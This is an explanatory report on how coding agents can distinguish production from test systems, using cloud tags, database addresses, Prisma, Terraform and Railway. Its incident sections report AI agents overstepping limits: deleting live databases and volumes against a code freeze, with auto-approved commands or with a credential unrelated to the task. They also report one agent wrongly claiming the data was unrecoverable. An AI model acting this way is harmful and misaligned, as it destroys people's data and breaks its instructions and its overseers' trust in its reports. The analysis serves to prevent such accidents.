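Google's documents don't all follow this standard. Its example of access rules uses the key `env`. Another Google Cloud guide with the same title, *Tags overview*, uses `Env` in the text and `ENV` in the diagram, and suggests the value `dev` for all non-production projects. A company that copied this guide would have no badges, and its agents could not tell a staging project from a developer's experiment. That distinction matters less for avoiding damage to live systems than having a separate value for production, `prod`, which the guide does include.

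### OpenTelemetry's attribute

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that programs send about their own operation, such as logs and response times. Its document *Deployment* defines the attribute `deployment.environment.name`, which has four standard values: `development`, `test`, `staging` and `production`. A program must use one of these if it applies, and may otherwise use a custom value such as `demo`. Sending `prod` breaks this rule because `production` is already the standard value for that environment.

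The list of values is fairly new. An earlier version of the OpenTelemetry page gave only two examples, staging and production, and marked the attribute, which is now stable, as in development. OpenTelemetry has deprecated an older attribute, `deployment.environment`, but programs that nobody has updated may still send it. An agent that searches a company's logs for only the new attribute could miss an old production system.

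Under the standard, a `frontend` service in production and one in staging count as the same service, even if the attribute differs between them. An agent that searches the logs for `service.name=frontend` will therefore get entries from both copies, and has to filter by environment before drawing conclusions about either.

Like NODE_ENV and APP_ENV, the attribute describes the program that sends the data, not the database that the program uses. It is still better evidence than NODE_ENV, because nobody needs to set the attribute to "production" to make a program run faster.

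Google Cloud connects this standard to its tags through App Hub, a service where companies register their applications. When a team marks an application as `PRODUCTION`, App Hub adds a matching tag to the application's registered resources and links that tag to OpenTelemetry's `production`. Nobody can edit the tag directly, so an agent can't relabel a machine that way. But App Hub doesn't tag individual machines inside a group, and a company can't convert its existing environment tags into App Hub tags.

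### How many resources carry useful tags

An agent also needs to know how often companies follow the official advice on tags. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) at Sola Security, a vendor, studied the related problem of finding out who is responsible for a cloud resource. In the one organization they studied, nobody used the standard owner and team tags. They also note that one company may put the owner in a tag, another in the resource's name, and a third only in its work tickets.

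Environment tags could be more complete than owner tags, because a system's environment changes less often than the people who look after it, but the study covered only one organization, which isn't enough to confirm this. It shows that a company may leave a standard tag completely unused, so an agent should not infer much from a missing tag.

Gilat and colleagues also tested whether agents could recover the missing information from other records, using 100 AWS resources of 50 types. One agent, Claude Code, had read-only access to the company's systems and no prior knowledge of the company. The researchers' own system first analyzed how the company recorded ownership, then searched its tickets, code history and audit logs. The researchers pooled the owners the two systems proposed and checked the evidence for each.

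| | Researchers' system | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the verified owners found (weighted) | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| Share of proposed owners that were correct (weighted) | 86.6% | 77.4% |

The weights are higher for finding people who build or run a resource than for finding someone who once mentioned it. Both recall figures are probably too high, because an owner that neither system found doesn't count as missed. The researchers were also testing their own design. Still, the gap suggests that learning a company's habits first helps an agent a great deal, as it helped software read locations from router names. For an unmarked database, the same records might include a ticket about a customer's missing order or a script that deploys the live site.

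Names can be inconsistent even in a company with a written rule. Seagen's *Naming conventions* uses `prd` in names such as `rg-agw-prd-002`, but lists an automatic check that people follow the convention as still to do.

A high overall tagging rate can also hide gaps among the resources where tags matter most. Suppose a company has 1,000 cloud resources, and 900 of them carry an environment tag. Most of the tagged resources are virtual machines that a script creates and tags. Another 40 of the 1,000 are databases that people set up by hand over many years, and only 10 of those have the tag. The company has tagged 90% of its resources, but an agent about to delete a database has a 25% chance of finding a tag on it.

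### A test tenant with access to corporate email

A correct label can still give a poor idea of how much harm is possible. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion into its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group it describes as sponsored by the Russian state. According to Microsoft (2024), the attackers got in through an account in an old "non-production test tenant". A tenant is an organization's own directory of users and applications in Microsoft's cloud, and a company can have more than one.

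The attack began in late November 2023, and the later accounts give these steps:

1. The attackers tried a small number of passwords on many accounts. One worked on the test account, which did not have multifactor authentication, the second check that a login normally requires, as Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains.
2. They used that account to take over an old test application, which had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment", in Microsoft's words as quoted in iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*.
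3. They created more applications, and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them.
4. They used the old test application to give the new ones a role that can open mailboxes.

The attackers read a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of employees in cybersecurity and legal work. They took some emails and attached documents. In *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked how a test account could have access to executives' email.

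Microsoft did not indicate that the "non-production" label was wrong, and the tenant may well have been a test system that no customer depended on. But the label describes only the tenant's purpose, and the harm came from what the test application could reach. Keeping the application in a separate tenant did not prevent the harm, because someone had given it access across the boundary.

An agent that sorts security warnings could easily make this mistake. If it ranks every warning by environment, a test account without multifactor authentication goes near the bottom of the list. Before ranking it, the agent should check what the account and its applications can reach elsewhere. On Google Cloud, for example, it could read the list of permissions on the production project:

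```
$ gcloud projects get-iam-policy shop-live
bindings:
- members:
  - serviceAccount:tester@shop-test.iam.gserviceaccount.com
  role: roles/editor
```

A service account is a login for a program, and its address includes the ID of the project that it belongs to. In this example, a program from `shop-test` can change almost anything in `shop-live`. Anyone who takes over that program, including an agent that runs inside it, can damage production from a correctly labelled test project.

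Test systems can also hold live data, as GitLab's staging database did when it held the best remaining copy. An `environment: staging` tag on that database would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the data was live. An agent therefore needs to check the data as well as the tag before it deletes a staging system or gives an outsider access to it.

### Looking up the project and its tag

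The invented shop's settings file contained `CLOUD_PROJECT=shop-core` and the database address `db-7.internal`. Suppose the shop uses Google Cloud, and an agent wants to know whether that database is in production before it deletes old orders. Optum, a health company, has instructions for coding agents that recommend beginning with the current project and with words such as "dev", "nonprod", "prod" and "sandbox" in project names. With some of the output left out, the agent's session might look like this:

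```
$ gcloud config get-value project
shop-core

$ gcloud projects describe shop-core
name: Shop core
projectNumber: '481516234200'

$ getent hosts db-7.internal
10.20.0.7   db-7.internal

$ gcloud sql instances list --project=shop-core
NAME     PRIVATE_ADDRESS
orders   10.20.0.7

$ gcloud resource-manager tags bindings list --effective \
    --parent=//cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects/481516234200
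inherited: true
namespacedTagValue: 123/environment/development
```

The first two commands identify the project, but neither `shop-core` nor "Shop core" contains an environment word, so Optum's advice about names doesn't help. The next two commands connect the hostname to a database in that project. This step is easy to forget, but without it the agent might read the tag of a project that doesn't contain the database. The match is good evidence but not proof, because two separate private networks can use the same address.

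The last command lists the project's tags. Google Cloud's *gcloud resource-manager tags bindings* describes `list` as showing the tags bound to a resource, and the `--effective` option adds inherited ones. The result is `development`, inherited from a folder. Someone put the project in a development folder, which makes production less likely, but the shop may have gone live there later. Since the task is to delete orders, the agent should look at the newest orders or ask the developer before it continues.

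Other results would call for different conclusions:

| Result | What it establishes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No current project | `gcloud` has no default, but the database still belongs to some project | Find the project from the database's address |
| No tags | Nobody has marked the project or the folders above it | Treat the environment as unknown |
| A permission error | The agent may not read the tags, which may well exist | Ask someone who can |
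| `production`, set on the project itself | Someone chose this value for this project | Stop and ask before deleting |
| `dev` in the project's ID, `production` in the tag | The team may have promoted the project and been unable to change the ID | Treat it as production |
| `prod` in the project's ID, `development` in the tag | One of them is wrong | Treat it as production until someone explains |

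On AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` prints the account's 12-digit number but not its name, and many logins lack permission to look up the name, so the agent may have to ask which number is production. On Azure, `az account show` prints both the subscription's name and its ID. Both commands describe the agent's current login, but a database's address can lead to another account. The agent therefore has to find the database itself and read its tags with `aws rds list-tags-for-resource` or `az resource show`.

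Two tools on the same machine can also use different projects. According to Google Cloud's documentation, `gcloud` uses its saved project unless the command includes `--project`. Pulumi, a tool that creates cloud resources from code, ignores that saved project and takes its project from environment variables such as GOOGLE_PROJECT, according to an answer in Pulumi's community archive. If the saved project is `shop-core` but a developer has set GOOGLE_PROJECT to `shop-live`, the agent could check `gcloud`, see `shop-core`, and then run Pulumi and change the live project.

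The agent can avoid part of this problem by naming the project in every command that changes something, for example with `--project=shop-core`. It should also leave out `--quiet`, which skips all of `gcloud`'s prompts and accepts the default answers. Many scripts include it so that they can run unattended, but when the agent is deleting a database, it skips the confirmation prompt that would give the agent one more chance to notice it has the wrong one.

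## Databases whose addresses do not name their environment: Replit 2025 and Supabase 2026

With a cloud login, an agent can trace an address like `db-7.internal` to a project and read the project's tag. Many small teams instead rent a database from a hosted service such as Neon or Supabase, and their agents may have only the database's address. The service generates most of that address, so the address usually doesn't name the environment.

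### Addresses built from generated identifiers

Replit is a service where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, and it uses Neon to host databases. Replit's *Development and production databases* gives the pattern of a Neon address:

```
postgresql://neondb_owner:<password>@<host>.<region>.neon.tech/<db>?sslmode=require
```

The host is a generated code, the endpoint ID, which starts with `ep-`. A shop might have these three addresses, shown without the user and password:

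```
ep-quiet-lake-482913.us-east-2.aws.neon.tech/neondb
ep-quiet-lake-482913-pooler.us-east-2.aws.neon.tech/neondb
ep-old-river-771204.us-east-2.aws.neon.tech/neondb
```

The first two addresses lead to the same database. The ending `-pooler` only sends the connection through a program that shares a few connections among many users. The third address leads to a different database. An agent can tell from the addresses that the provider is Neon and roughly where the servers are, but not which database holds customers' orders.

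Supabase's direct addresses have the form `db.<reference>.supabase.co`, where the reference is a string of random letters. The user and the database are both named `postgres` by default. Addresses for the shared pooler put the reference in the user name, and many projects have the same host. An agent that prints only the host, to keep the password out of its output, could therefore see the same text for a live project and a test project.

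Two different databases can also have the same address. Replit's newer development databases, which run on its own system, Helium, have the same address inside every project, although each project has its own database.

On Replit, the provider's name in a database's address can help show whether the database is in production. New development databases have used Helium since 4 December 2025, while the live databases of published apps are on Neon. An address containing `helium` therefore suggests a development database, but one containing `neon.tech` could belong to a live database or an older development one.

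### Replit: one database for development and live use

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building on the platform. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and SaaStr concluded that Replit had no way to enforce it.

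*Artificial intelligence*, from heise online, describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database "appeared empty". The command runs the project's script named `db:push`. Scripts with this name usually change a database's tables to match the code. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from the database-tool company Prisma, warns that such commands delete any data that no longer fits.

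The agent's explanation is weak evidence because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. If the database did appear empty before the command ran, something else may have emptied it, or the agent's query may have failed.

Lemkin got the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked after all, while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. He lost about 100 hours of work. He described the app as a demo, though the data was real.

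Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. TechTarget reports that he also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which may explain its mistake about recovery. The number of records and the details of the freeze come from Lemkin.

Development and live use shared one database under the old arrangement, according to both SaaStr and Replit's documentation. SaaStr admits that it had never expected this. If the agent believed it was working in development, it was correct, but its commands still changed live data. Comparing the development and live addresses would have shown that they were the same, which should have been a reason to stop.

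### What Replit changed

Masad announced on 20 July that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. When Digital Watch described the separation in *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the feature was in beta and gave each app a development database by default.

Today, `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the live one in the published app. The agent can read live data through a read-only copy, but Replit doesn't let it change the live database. This protects the data even when the agent is wrong about which database is live.

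The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it deletes a column in development, publishing the app deletes that column from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning.

While Replit was making the change, an agent that trusted the label in Replit's database pane could have mistaken a live database for a development one. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user reported that the pane suddenly had "Development Database" at the top, although the database held live data from real users. Another user replied that only the interface had changed so far and that Replit would separate existing apps' databases later.

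Users can also undo the separation. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who found it annoying to have two databases was advised to put the development database's address in the published app's settings. Doing so makes the development database live, whatever its label.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complained that the agent kept assuming development and production shared a database after Replit had separated them. The agent had been writing data to the development database, where it would never reach the live app. Repeatedly documenting the separation didn't solve the problem.

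Replit's `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` variable, like `NODE_ENV`, is easy to misread. It describes Replit's own platform, so an agent may find it set to `production` in a development shell. `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT=1` marks the published app.

### Why Prisma empties a shadow database

The Supabase accident involved Prisma, a tool that JavaScript and TypeScript programs use to work with databases. A developer describes the tables in a schema file, and Prisma also keeps a folder of migrations, which are files of SQL commands that build the same tables step by step. The command `prisma migrate diff` can check whether the folder and the schema file match.

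To find out what tables the migrations produce, Prisma has to run them somewhere. It uses a second, temporary database called a shadow database, and the comparison works like this:

1. Prisma empties the shadow database.
2. It runs every migration in the folder, in order.
3. It reads the structure of the resulting tables.
4. It compares that structure with the schema file and reports the differences.

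The first step is necessary because a command that creates a table normally fails if the table already exists. Any leftover tables would also appear as false differences.

When Prisma creates the shadow database itself, during the related command `prisma migrate dev`, it uses a name starting with `prisma_migrate_shadow_db_`, which makes the database's purpose clear, and deletes the database afterwards. But some cloud services don't let programs create databases, so developers there have to create one by hand and give Prisma its address, and Prisma will empty whatever database is at that address.

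Prisma warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases, because that "might delete all the data in your database". A script could compare the two addresses, but a simple text comparison would not detect that they lead to the same Neon database if only one includes `-pooler`. According to Madden, Prisma empties the shadow database without asking for confirmation.

### The emptied Supabase project

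The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that a coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 emptied the live Supabase database of a personal website on 28 July 2026. The report is based on a Reddit post by the developer, Alone_Ad_3375, titled "and just like that Opus 5 ultracode wipes the entire database". The developer wrote that the database was wiped within ten minutes of trying Claude Code.

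According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the tables and content. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma emptied the database and began rebuilding its tables from an outdated migrations folder.

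The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted users, reviews, likes, 21 comparison configurations and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault.

The developer recovered 96 pages from backups with the help of another model, Gemini 3.6, but had no backup of 21 others and had to rebuild them, according to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*. The damage was limited because a program had generated the lost pages and could regenerate them within minutes. The site had almost no users, and the developer treated it as a testing ground. An agent that read this description might have thought the database was disposable, even though it was the site's only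 live copy.

Two users of another hosting company, Railway, reported the same mistake, which makes the technical explanation more credible. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the developer azarapersi describes personally running the command with a live database's address. The database had been healthy, with 66 migrations applied, but had no tables afterwards.

The other report, bushmasterhtps, in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, shows that the command took the shadow database's address from a variable:

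```
--shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"
```

Someone reviewing the command would have had to look up the variable's value to find the target. Even then, they might not have recognized it as a production database, because the host was `interchange.proxy.rlwy.net` and the database was called `railway`. The report lists the environment as "production" separately from the address.

Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database. It plans migrations by comparing two versions of the schema without connecting to any database, so this mistake is impossible. It also records a version in each database and will not run a migration written for a different version. This check compares table structures, so it would not catch a wrong address if staging and production were at the same version, although Madden presents it as protection against wrong addresses. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with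 live credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

### What each agent could have noticed

| Signal | Replit, July 2025 | Supabase, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The same for development and live use | A generated code with no environment word |
| Words in the command | `db:push`, which names no environment | `--shadow-database-url`, which implies a disposable database |
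| User's instructions | A freeze on changes | Permission to run commands and repair the tables |
| Contents | Empty, according to the agent | Users, reviews and nearly 130 tool entries |
| Confirmation before the loss | None reported | None |

In the Supabase case, the only word describing the database was "shadow", and it was there because the agent had chosen that option, so it was not independent evidence that the database was disposable. The environment name that Rails stores in a database is better evidence because Rails reads it from the database itself.

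The agent may have thought that the database was disposable, which is how Antipov describes the accident, or it may have known that the database was live but not that the option would erase it, since "diff" sounds like a command that only reads. Its confession fits both explanations. Checking the environment before every deletion would help only with the first mistake, as in the loss that Wisp traced. To avoid the second, the agent would need to read the documentation for the option before using it.

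### Evidence from a database's contents

When the address and labels are uninformative, an agent can look at the data. In the invented shop, it could run one query on the orders table:

```
$ psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders"
 count |         max
-------+---------------------
 61340 | 2026-10-07 09:14:22
```

If the query ran at 09:18 that day, the newest order was four minutes old. Unless somebody was testing at the time, the database is probably live.

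The number of rows is weaker evidence, because a test database can have more rows than a live one. The Register reports that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people for Lemkin, more than three times the number of real executives in his app. A rule that treated databases with fewer than 1,000 rows as disposable could have wrongly included the live database of the Supabase site, which had about 130 tool entries.

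A staging database copied from production has about as many rows as the original. Replit lets users copy data in the other direction, from development into a new live database, when they publish. The two databases then contain the same rows, including any test accounts, until somebody changes one of them.

An empty database may be unsafe to delete, because it may belong to a live app that has just launched, or an earlier accident may have emptied it. After the accident on Railway, the live database contained only Prisma's record of migrations, so it looked much like a new project's. In the incident that Wisp investigated, the tables managed by Prisma were empty but those of another program were untouched. An agent that looked only at the Prisma tables could have mistaken the database for a new one and reset it, losing the remaining data.

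Checking for recent writes is more informative on busy sites than on quiet ones. Suppose a small live shop receives two orders a week on average, at independent and random times. An agent that checks only the past day has about a 75% chance (e^(−2/7)) of finding no orders. To cut that chance to 5%, it would have to look back about ten and a half days. For a site with almost no users, like the Supabase project, it might have to look back months.

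Tests and scheduled jobs also create new rows, so a database with recent activity may not be in production. The agent can check what the rows contain. Several orders from `test@example.com` at exactly midnight suggest a scheduled test, while orders from different customers at irregular times suggest real use. But staging databases sometimes receive a continuous copy of live data, so even realistic new orders don't prove that customers use the database directly.

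A shadow database should be empty or contain only what the migrations put there, such as a list of countries. If the agent finds users or reviews in it, it has the wrong database and should stop, whether or not the data is live. Counting the reviews in the Supabase project would have revealed the problem before Prisma erased them.

### Comparing the target with the deployed site

The best evidence that a database is live is that the live site uses it. One of the two checks Replit suggests is to create something in the published app, such as an order, and look for it in the database. A new record is better than an old one, because an old order could also be in a staging copy. This check changes live data, so the agent should ask permission first or ask a person to create the record. If the record doesn't appear, the agent may only need to wait, because a read-only copy can lag behind the original.

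The second check is to compare the database's address with the one in the live site's settings. Replit advises comparing the endpoint IDs and ignoring `-pooler`. Both addresses contain passwords, so Replit warns users not to paste them into a chat. An agent with permission to read them can remove the user, password and `-pooler` before printing a Neon address:

```
$ echo "$DATABASE_URL" | sed 's/.*@//; s/-pooler//'
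ep-quiet-lake-482913.us-east-2.aws.neon.tech/neondb?sslmode=require
```

This would not work with Supabase's shared pooler, because the part that identifies the project is in the user name.

The live site may also read a different variable. For example, a Replit app can use `SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL` instead of `DATABASE_URL`, so the agent should find the line in the code that opens the connection. The settings may have changed since the site last started, too.

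If the addresses match, the agent should treat the database as live. If they differ, the database may still be live for a program other than the site, such as one that sends invoices, so the agent still needs to find out what else uses it.

The agent repairing the Supabase project could have avoided most of these checks by creating the shadow database itself. For example, it could create an empty database called `shop_shadow` on the developer's laptop and use this address:

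```
--shadow-database-url "postgres://shadow:PASSWORD@localhost:5432/shop_shadow"
```

The agent would still need to rule out a forwarded port. The user `shadow` should have access only to that database and exist only on the laptop's server, so if the address led to the live server, the login would fail before Prisma could empty anything.

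## Cloud resources deleted by coding agents: a Terraform project and PocketOS

In the Prisma case, the agent emptied a database but left the server running. An agent with access to a cloud account can delete the server too, along with its network and backups. Coding agents did this to two small companies in February and April 2026, with commands that didn't name an environment. The first command took its targets from a file on the developer's laptop, and the second identified its target by a random ID.

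### How Terraform decides what to delete

Terraform is a program that creates cloud resources from code. The developer gives each resource a name in the code, and the cloud provider gives the real resource an ID. Terraform records which name goes with which ID in a state file, stored by default as `terraform.tfstate` in the project's folder.

In the invented shop, the code might call the database `aws_db_instance.orders`, and the state file would connect that name to the server `db-7`. Three commands depend on this record:

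- `terraform plan` compares the code with the recorded resources and lists the changes it would make.
- `terraform apply` makes those changes, and creates anything in the code that has no entry in the state file.
- `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that the state file records.

Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources that match the code. The same command in the same folder can therefore have very different effects:

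| State file in the folder | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tries to create a second copy of everything | Deletes nothing |
| A new one, written while creating the second copy | Finishes the second copy | Deletes the second copy |
| The original | Changes only what differs from the code | Deletes the live system |

### The DataTalks.Club course platform

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses at DataTalks.Club, described his accident in a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already managed the live course platform with Terraform, and he added the new site to the same setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

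1. At about 10 p.m., the agent ran `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform began creating everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
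4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the resources.
5. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
6. The agent reported that it could not finish the job with AWS's tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It called this cleaner and simpler, since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought that was logical and let it continue.

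The command deleted the live database, its private network, the load balancers and the servers. The database held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS also deleted its automated snapshots, because the request was to delete everything.

To get faster help, Grigorev upgraded to an AWS support plan that added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it contained 1,943,200 rows.

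### Why the live system looked disposable

Grigorev's account mentions no misleading hostname or tag. The agent chose `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the resources, but that was true of both the duplicates and the live platform. The state file's name would not have helped distinguish them either, because Terraform uses the same default name in every project.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was "real". That mistake explains the duplicates but does not by itself explain the deletion. With the state file that Terraform had written on the new laptop, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous when the agent restored the original state file, which correctly recorded the live system.

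The agent could have listed the targets first. This is an invented example of the output, with most of it left out:

```
$ terraform plan -destroy
  # aws_db_instance.courses will be destroyed
  # aws_lb.courses will be destroyed
Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 38 to destroy.
```

The names alone would not have shown which copy was the duplicate, because the same code had created both copies and given them the same names. The agent needed to compare the IDs in the full output with those of the duplicates it had already found. It could also have checked when AWS created each database, since a duplicate would have been only about an hour old.

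Terraform normally prints such a list before it destroys anything and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

Creation dates would have been misleading a day later. During the recovery, Grigorev created an empty database in case he needed it, and later built the live one from the restored snapshot. This made the live database the newer of the two, and he had to be careful not to confuse them when he deleted the empty one.

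### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev moved the state file to AWS's S3 storage so that Terraform uses the same record on any computer. This prevents the mistake that created the duplicates, but it doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer. The shared file lists the live platform, so the command would now target that platform without anyone swapping a file.

To guard against that, he turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Someone has to turn it off before deleting the database. alexeyondata acknowledges that a command can turn it off, so an agent with enough permissions could do so too, but it would need an extra step whose only purpose is to allow a deletion.

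He also set up backups that Terraform does not manage and a nightly test of the automated backups. Around 3 a.m., a program builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a query to check that it works, and stops the database. Like a staging copy, this database holds nearly the same rows as the live one.

He now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself instead of letting Claude Code run them. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he took responsibility for the accident and emphasized limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command. He was also considering separate AWS accounts for the new site's development and production.

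### PocketOS: a staging task and a production volume

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its production database to Friday, 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted its systems on Railway, whose customers reported the same mistake with Prisma.

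The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage where a database on Railway keeps its files. To send the command, it needed an API token, a secret that lets a program act on someone's behalf, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.

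The request contained this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held production data. Railway's API deleted the volume and its attached backups without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

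### Why "staging" did not limit the command

Railway organizes an application as a project, which contains environments. According to Railway's *Environments*, every project starts with an environment called production. A team can duplicate production to make a staging environment with its own copy of each service.

Programs running in those environments are well separated. According to Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, each environment has its own private network, settings and stored data. Internal addresses are the same in each environment, so `postgres.railway.internal` connects a program in staging to the staging database and a program in production to the live one. An agent can't identify the environment from that address, but a program in staging can't use it to reach production.

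The agent's command didn't travel over either private network. It went to Railway's public API, where the token determines what the sender may change. Railway's *Public API* describes three types that users can create in the dashboard:

| Token | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project |

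In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab identifies the token as an account token. The token could therefore reach production even though the agent was working on staging.

The volume's ID didn't limit the command to staging either. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines a volume instance as a volume in a specific environment. One volume can have instances in several environments, according to *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a discussion started by mattijsdp. The agent's request gave a volume ID but no environment.

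The deletion could have reached production in two ways. The agent may have used the ID of a volume that existed only in production, or staging and production may each have had an instance of the same volume. In the second case, the agent could have found the ID while looking at staging and still deleted live data. Neither Crane nor Railway says which happened.

### The check in Railway's command-line program

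Railway's own command-line program checks the environment before it sends a deletion. The code of Docs.rs' *railwayapp 5.1.0*, a version that may be newer than the incident, performs these steps:

1. It looks for the volume in the selected environment, and stops if the volume isn't there.
2. It asks for confirmation, unless the user has added `--yes`.
3. It asks for a two-factor code if the account uses one.
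4. It sends the deletion request to the API, with only the volume's ID.

An agent that calls the API directly skips the first three steps. The confirmation question names the volume but not its environment, so someone who selected production by mistake might still approve the deletion.

The agent could have used the same program to look up the ID:

```
$ railway volume --environment staging list --json
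$ railway volume --environment production list --json
```

If the volume's ID appeared only in the production list, the agent had the wrong volume. If it appeared in both lists, the agent could not assume that deleting it would not affect production. If it appeared only in the staging list, the live data was probably safe, but nobody had asked the agent to delete the staging data.

The scope of a deletion can differ even between two parts of Railway's dashboard. In the forum thread *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, a user wanted to remove a staging database without losing the live one. A Railway employee replied that deleting the service from its own settings affects only the environment on screen, but deleting it under "Manage Services" removes it from all environments.

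### Where the reports disagree

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different account of the task. It reports that the agent was doing routine "infrastructure optimisation", misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", and admitted failing to check an "environment" tag.

Crane's post includes none of these details. He describes a staging task and says that the agent decided on its own to delete the volume. The agent's statement, which Business Today also prints, mentions a volume ID that environments might share, but it doesn't mention a tag. There may have been no environment tag, so the incident is poor evidence that agents ignore them.

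In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. The token did give the agent access to live infrastructure, but Crane says explicitly that the task was in staging.

Reports also differ on whether PocketOS lost data permanently. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored the three-month-old backup, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Jacobs reported that PocketOS permanently lost the data from the months between the backup and the deletion, and Techzine also wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover recent data.

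Crane's later update contradicts this. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his 27 April post, in which he says Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab agrees that the customer got all of it back. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

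### The agent's explanation of itself

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID, and had not read Railway's documentation.

This statement, like the explanation that Replit's agent gave, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards. A model might answer this way if it had assumed the command affected only staging, or if it had never considered the environment and was producing a plausible reason.

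The session's log could confirm parts of the statement by showing whether the agent had looked up the volume's environment or opened the documentation. If the agent had written "this only affects staging" before it sent the command, that would be much better evidence of a wrong assumption than its later explanation. Crane published the command and the later explanation but not the steps in between.

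The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive git commands. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The rule's purpose may well cover the deletion, but the agent could have written this part of its confession just by looking for a rule that seemed to fit.

### What Railway changed

Before the incident, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. The deletion of a volume's backups had made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway delayed that deletion too.

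The delay would have helped PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would be less useful for a database that a company opens once a month to send invoices, since the 48 hours could pass before anyone noticed the loss. In August 2026, Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so a team needs another copy elsewhere.

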